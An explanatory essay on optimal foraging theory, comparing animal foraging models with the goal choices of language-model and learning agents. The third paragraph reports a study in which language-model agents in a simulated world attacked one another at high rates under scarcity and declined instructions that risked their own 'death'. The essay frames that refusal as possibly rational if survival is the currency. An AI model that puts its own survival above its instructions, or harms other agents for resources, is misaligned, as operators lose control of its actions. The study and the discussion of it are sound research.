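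*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five models in a potion-brewing game. On every turn, the player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe. People chose the same potion as on the previous turn 54 per cent of the time, and most of the models repeated their choice more often. During learning, GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B brewed more potions correctly than people did, but they did worse on a surprise test of all the recipes, apparently because they had kept making potions they already knew. In a separate task, most models also differed from people in how long they persisted with a goal, though Gemini 2.5 Pro's tendencies were similar to people's.

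Repeating a known recipe is not overstaying, because the recipe works every time and so does not deplete like a patch. Nobody rewarded the players for learning other recipes, either. Repetition is the best policy if the currency is successful potions, but it wastes turns if the currency is the number of recipes learned. The experiment shows that models and people choose differently, but without a stated currency it cannot show which choose better.

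The same limitation applies to a 2025 simulation by Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami, *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, which is based on Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents move about gathering a resource. The language-model agents used up energy and died if it reached zero, and they could gather, share, reproduce or attack one another. In the strongest models, attack rates rose above 80 per cent when resources were extremely scarce. Unlike the study of households sharing an energy reserve, this one has no calculated optimum, so we can't tell from the attack rates whether the agents gathered resources well. When Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal area, compliance fell from 100 to 33 per cent. Refusing was the better choice if the currency is survival, but not if it is treasure.

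## What a match or a mismatch with the optimum shows

A mismatch with the optimum usually counts against the model if the forager is an animal, and against the agent or its training if the forager is artificial. The difference lies in the premises behind each comparison. For an animal there are three:

1. Natural selection favours fitness, and has brought the animal's foraging close to the best available.
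2. Fitness rises with the currency, such as energy gained per unit of time.
3. The model has the right constraints, including the gain function, the travel time and what the animal knows.

If all three premises are true, the animal should stay in each patch for the calculated time. If it stays longer, at least one of them is false, but the result does not show which. Biologists usually suspect the currency or the constraints, because these are rough guesses about a particular animal.

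An artificial agent that does worse than the calculated optimum has fallen short, however it came to behave as it does, provided that its designer set the objective and the optimum is the best that any agent with the same information and abilities could do on that objective. The researcher can still get the optimum wrong, for instance by ignoring the discount factor. If the designer wanted a high long-run rate but trained the agent on discounted reward, the fault may lie in the choice of training objective.

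A mismatch can also be evidence that the animal is making a mistake, if the biologist has measured fitness directly. Nonacs and Dill (1993), in *Is Satisficing an Alternative to Optimal Foraging Theory?*, discuss a study by Ritchie in which 63 per cent of Columbian ground squirrels foraged optimally and the rest had lower reproductive success. Lower reproductive success is better evidence of a mistake than a shortfall in food alone, although squirrels in poor health might both choose food badly and raise fewer young.

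A match with the optimum is stronger evidence for a theory when fewer rival theories predict the same result. Suppose a biologist gives the marginal value theorem a 50 per cent chance of describing some animal, and nine in ten rival theories share its prediction that the animal will stay longer in a patch after a longer journey. Finding that trend raises the theorem's chance only to about 53 per cent. If just one in ten rivals predicted the animal's exact residence time as well as the theorem does, a match with that time would raise the chance from 50 to about 91 per cent.

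### Objections to assuming adaptation

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made the best-known case against assuming that selection has perfected each trait, in *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979). They complained that biologists split an organism into traits and propose an adaptive story for each one. Gould and Lewontin argued that these biologists accept only one limit on perfection, the trade-off between competing demands, and so treat even a trait's imperfection as a result of adaptation.

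Some traits may be by-products of how an animal develops or is built. They resemble spandrels, the tapering spaces left over where a dome rests on arches. Artists may decorate these spaces, but the builders did not put up the arches to create them. A starling might respond too strongly to its last journey because its memory gives more weight to recent events of every kind, not because selection favoured that response in foraging.

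Course notes from UC Santa Cruz compare the method that Gould and Lewontin attacked to a computer program that returns to the start whenever it gets the wrong answer. In this picture, a biologist who tries hard enough will always find an adaptive explanation. The notes call the picture a caricature but credit the critique with making researchers take non-adaptive explanations more seriously.

Oystercatchers' choice of mussels provides an example of a reasonable revision to a foraging model. A model based only on the energy in a mussel predicts that the birds will choose the largest ones, but they often leave these untouched. The largest mussels take so long to open that their profitability is low. This explanation came after the prediction failed, but anyone can check it by timing how long the birds take to open mussels of different sizes.

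In *Faith and Foraging* (1987), Gray traces the idea of optimal design back through the natural theologians to Aristotle. The theologians took the fit between organisms and their surroundings as evidence for a creator. Darwin replaced the creator with natural selection but kept the assumption that the fit existed. This history is a good reason to check the assumption, but not evidence that it is false. Gray's review of the evidence matters more. He concluded that foraging models had failed dismally, whereas Schoener, writing in the same volume, concluded that tests had often verified them. Stephens sides more with Schoener but advises readers to compare the two.

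Pierce and Ollason list eight objections to optimal foraging theory, with the one they consider most important first. To say that selection maximises an animal's feeding rate, a biologist must treat feeding as separate from everything else the animal does. But when an animal feeds more slowly to avoid predators, the two activities can't be separated. The biologist can redefine the activity as feeding while avoiding predators, but they argue that the only way to identify such an activity is to look for something the animal appears to maximise, which makes the argument circular.

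Some critics also doubt that natural selection could reach the optimum. The best behaviour changes as the environment and the population change, and it may require an animal to carry two different versions of a gene, in which case some of its offspring will lack the combination. Animals that learn by the rules theorists had studied would need infinite time to reach the optimum exactly, but this matters little in practice, because a forager can come very close to the best rate long before its behaviour is exactly right.

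Pierce and Ollason are more persuasive about how biologists test their models. If a biologist counts a model as successful whenever the data do not differ significantly from its prediction, small experiments favour the model. Suppose birds stay 20 per cent longer than the model predicts on average, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between birds. A test with five birds would usually miss this error, while one with 50 would almost always detect it. Biologists can avoid the problem by reporting the size of the error and its margin of uncertainty.

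Researchers have interpreted the mismatch in Cowie's experiment with great tits differently. The birds at first appeared to stay too long in each patch, but after Cowie allowed for the difference in energy use between searching and travelling, the remaining gap was not significant. Pierce and Ollason object that Cowie should have measured that energy use before concluding that the birds foraged optimally. Carmel and Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-Gap Robust-Satisficing Model of Foraging Behavior*, class the same study as a case of overstaying, because the average stay was close to the prediction in five experiments but 20 to 50 per cent too long in seven.

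### What the models test

Stephen Stearns and Paul Schmid-Hempel replied to Pierce and Ollason in the same issue. They rejected the charge that fitness is a circular idea, because each model gives it a definite meaning. In population genetics, for example, fitness is the measure of reproductive success that best predicts changes in gene frequencies. They agreed more with the later objections, which concern testing.

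The main defence is that biologists assume optimality and test a particular combination of currency and constraints, which they reject when a prediction fails. John Maynard Smith took this position in 1978, and Stephens and Krebs defended it in their 1986 book, which has a chapter on the spandrels critique. Nonacs and Dill agree that ecologists should not try to test whether animals are optimal overall. A perfectly adapted animal leaves the most offspring by definition, so no observation could contradict the claim.

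This defence is sound, but it limits what a successful prediction can show. As Pierce and Ollason point out, a biologist who assumes that animals are optimal cannot also count a match as evidence that they are. Orzack and Sober, in *Optimality models & the test of adaptationism*, observe that it had remained unclear how tests of particular models bear on the general claim. One reasonable approach would be to choose many models and check their assumptions before seeing which ones fit, then count how often their predictions succeed.

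The defence also requires that some combinations of currency and constraints fail, as they did in Nonacs and Dill's experiments with the ant *Lasius pallitarsis*. Nonacs and Dill fed colonies on liquid diets of five strengths and measured how much the brood grew for each load of food. The ants preferred the stronger food when two patches differed only in food strength, and the safer patch when they differed only in danger.

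In the main experiment, the better food was in the more dangerous patch. Ants that maximised energy would always have preferred that patch, and ants that minimised deaths would always have preferred the other, but the ants did neither. The difference in energy did not significantly predict their choices, but the difference in expected colony growth explained 82 per cent of the variation. The ants used both patches equally when the extra growth from the better food roughly made up for the workers lost in collecting it.

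The researchers measured growth separately from the ants' choices, so they did not have to infer the currency from the behaviour it was meant to explain. This answers Pierce and Ollason's charge of circularity, at least in this case.

### Satisficing

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, introduced *satisficing* in 1955. A satisficer accepts an option that meets a minimum requirement instead of looking for the best one. In 1992 the ecologist David Ward proposed satisficing as an alternative to optimal foraging theory, which in Ward's view lacked competing models. Ward cited the ant experiments because colonies grew no faster on the full-strength diet than on the half-strength one, so either would have been good enough. But the ants still preferred the stronger food.

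Nonacs and Dill argue that satisficing is either untestable or a kind of optimisation. If it means doing enough to survive and reproduce, every living species satisfices. If it means meeting some higher requirement, someone has to specify that requirement. Ward also used the term for animals that rely on simple rules because they lack time or information. Nonacs and Dill reply that a quick, fairly accurate rule may be the optimal choice for an animal that must decide within a second. Animals with better rules would replace those that used a much worse one.

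Their reply works against a vague version of satisficing but not against every version. Suppose a forager leaves each patch as soon as it has gathered 500 units, however long it travels between patches and however much food remains. An experimenter can easily test this rule by changing the travel time.

*Imperfectly optimal animals*, by Janetos and Cole (1981), compares optimal policies with simple rules that animals might plausibly use. The optimal policies always had higher expected payoffs, but the difference was very small when good feeding sites did not last long and the animals could not move far. Under those conditions, an observer could hardly tell an optimiser from an animal with a simple rule by its success alone.

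### Robust satisficing

Carmel and Ben-Haim turned satisficing into a mathematical model of when to leave a patch. Their forager has t minutes left. It can stay where it is, where it estimates it will gain a units of energy per minute, or move to another patch, where it expects b units per minute but uses c units on the journey. Staying should therefore yield a × t units, and leaving should yield b × t − c. A forager that maximises its expected gain picks the option with the larger total.

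A robust satisficer needs at least M units. It knows that both estimates may be wrong, but not by how much or with what probability. The *robustness* of a choice is the largest fraction by which the yields can fall short of the estimates while the forager still gets M units:

robustness of staying = 1 − M / (a × t)

robustness of leaving = 1 − (M + c) / (b × t)

A choice has zero robustness if its estimated gain is less than M. The forager makes the more robust choice. Suppose it has 100 minutes left, its patch yields 8 units a minute, it expects other patches to yield 10, and the journey uses 100 units. It expects to gain 800 units if it stays and 900 if it leaves.

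| Units the forager needs | Robustness of staying | Robustness of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 75% | 70% |
| 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 600 | 25% | 30% |

A forager that needs 600 units should leave, as a maximiser would, but one that needs only 200 should stay, because staying lets it tolerate a larger error in its estimates. The journey uses 100 units however poor the next patch is, and this fixed loss matters most when yields are very low. Robust satisficing and the marginal value theorem disagree only when other patches look better, plenty of time remains and the forager needs little. The robust satisficer then stays longer than the theorem prescribes.

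Carmel and Ben-Haim compared the two models using 26 studies of leaving times. They count 19 of the studies in favour of robust satisficing because the animals stayed significantly longer than the theorem predicts. Four studies matched the theorem, and three contradicted both models.

This is weak support for robust satisficing in particular. Nonacs's survey had already covered 24 of the 26 studies, so these studies add little independent evidence that animals overstay. Carmel and Ben-Haim could not measure how much food the animals needed. They inferred that the requirement was low because some animals had unlimited food outside the experiment and none died. But researchers in several other studies kept the animals at 80 to 90 per cent of their normal weight, which may have made their need for food more pressing.

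The model also doesn't seem to explain overstaying in many laboratory tasks, where travel takes time but little extra energy. If a journey takes d minutes and no extra energy, leaving should bring in b × (t − d) units. The same fractional error then reduces the totals for staying and leaving by the same proportion, so the choice with the larger expected gain is always more robust, however much the forager needs. A robust satisficer would therefore behave exactly like a maximiser, but the rats that Kane and colleagues tested overstayed in such a task.

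Another weakness is that the model applies the patch's current yield to all the remaining time, though the yield falls as the patch is depleted. In the worked example, a forager that made this assumption after 86 steps would overestimate its gain from the next 60 steps by about a third.

Nonacs's state-dependent foragers also overstay, because they must avoid starvation and predators. The 19 studies therefore do not distinguish between the two explanations. An experimenter could distinguish between them by varying the danger of moving while holding the food requirement and the energy used in travel constant. Overstaying should change with danger in Nonacs's model but not in Carmel and Ben-Haim's. Changing only the energy requirement would be less informative, because hunger affects the best policy in both models.

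Carmel and Ben-Haim accept that their forager still optimises something, since it trades energy against robustness. Their model is therefore best understood as an optimality model with an unusual currency. Like the energy budget rule, it gives the forager a minimum requirement. However, a forager following the energy budget rule maximises its probability of meeting that requirement, while a robust satisficer does not use probabilities.

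### Telling leaving rules apart

Even an exact match does not show how a forager decides when to leave. In the worked example with a travel time of 50 steps, the best stay is 86 steps. A forager could stay that long by leaving when a timer reaches 86 steps, when it has gathered 1,730 units, or when the yield falls to 12.7 units per step. It could follow any of these rules without knowing the travel time or the long-run rate.

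Changing the environment distinguishes them. The table shows how long each forager would stay if it kept its old rule, with the resulting loss in long-run rate in brackets. The last column gives the best length of stay in the new environment.

| Environment | Fixed time | Fixed amount | Fixed yield | Best stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86 (0%) | 86 (0%) | 86 (0%) | 86 |
| Travel takes 100 steps | 86 (2%) | 86 (2%) | 86 (2%) | 115 |
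| Every patch holds twice as much | 86 (0%) | 34 (19%) | 155 (9%) | 86 |
| Forager takes 2% of the remaining food per step instead of 1% | 86 (5%) | 43 (2%) | 78 (3%) | 57 |

With a longer journey, the three simple rules all give the same residence time, which differs from the theorem's. Doubling the food makes the simple rules differ from one another, but the timer then gives the optimal time. Only changing the speed of depletion produces a different residence time for each simple rule and for the theorem.

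A forager loses little by ignoring a longer journey. If an animal still left each patch after eating a fixed amount when every patch held twice as much food, it would lose 19 per cent of its intake rate, so this would be much stronger evidence that it could not adjust.

A forager that uses a timer might reset it by trial and error and eventually match the optimum in each environment. Experimenters should therefore look at the first visits after a change as well as at settled behaviour.

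Stephens describes an experiment by Kamil, Yoerg and Clements that examined more than average residence times. Blue jays could feed at a poor but steady patch or at a better one that gave three, six or nine prey at a fixed rate and then nothing. The number of prey in the better patch stayed the same throughout each treatment, often for as long as two months, so the best policy was to count the prey and leave after the last one.

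The researchers recorded how many prey a jay had caught each time it left a patch. If the jays had only counted their catches, they would always have left after the same number. If they had only waited for a run of bad luck, the number would have varied more. The results suggested that the jays combined the two rules. Kamil and colleagues consider this a safe policy, because a bird that only counted would miss any extra prey if the patch improved, while one that only waited for a run of bad luck might leave too early.

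Artificial agents need the same kind of test. Wispinski and colleagues tested their agents only at distances within the range used in training, so the agents might have learned how long to stay in a patch for each distance without learning a rule that works in other conditions. Tests with longer journeys and with patches whose rewards decline at a different rate would help to show what they had learned. A researcher can run the same saved agent through all these tests with its learning switched off, whereas a starling may learn from each test and behave differently in the next.
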